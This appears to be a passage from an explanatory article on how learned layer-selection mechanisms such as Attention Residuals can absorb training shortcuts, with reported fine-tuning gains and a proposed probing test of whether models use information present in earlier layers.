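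Learned selection can follow the same shortcut as the rest of the network. Suppose "1" is the right count for 95% of the training words. Selecting B's output then lowers the loss on most of them, and training might produce the query (1, 0) instead of (0, 1). For "distribution", B's output then gets a weight of 0.71 and the total is (2.4, 0.2), so the model answers "1" although A's output is still available. To avoid this, the training examples would have to include enough words on which the shortcut fails, as with refitting a last layer.

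According to *Delta Attention Residuals*, earlier work found that already trained models tend not to use connections added during fine-tuning, so adding them may have no effect. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by keeping the ordinary stream and adding the selected outputs to it. Using this approach with several queries per layer, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.2 points higher on GSM8K than a model given the same further training without it.

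None of the gains reported for these language models was measured by comparing what a probe can decode with what the model answers. Higher benchmark scores don't show that the gap between the two has narrowed, because it can widen while the answers improve, as it did during the pretraining of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

A direct test would train both designs on the same data and probe them at the position where they answer. With Attention Residuals, researchers should probe each layer's output as well as the weighted sum that reaches the unembedding. If a probe finds the answer in an earlier output but not in the sum, the weighting has lost it. If the probe finds it in both, the readout is the more likely problem. LAYA comes closest to testing whether a model uses the information in each layer, because Vessio removed layers one at a time. When the classifier was identifying painting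 styles, removing the layer with the most weight lowered its confidence in its answer by an average of 58 points. In a language model, researchers could instead raise the weight of the output in which the probe finds the right answer. They could then compare the errors this corrects with those corrected by raising the weight of a random earlier output.
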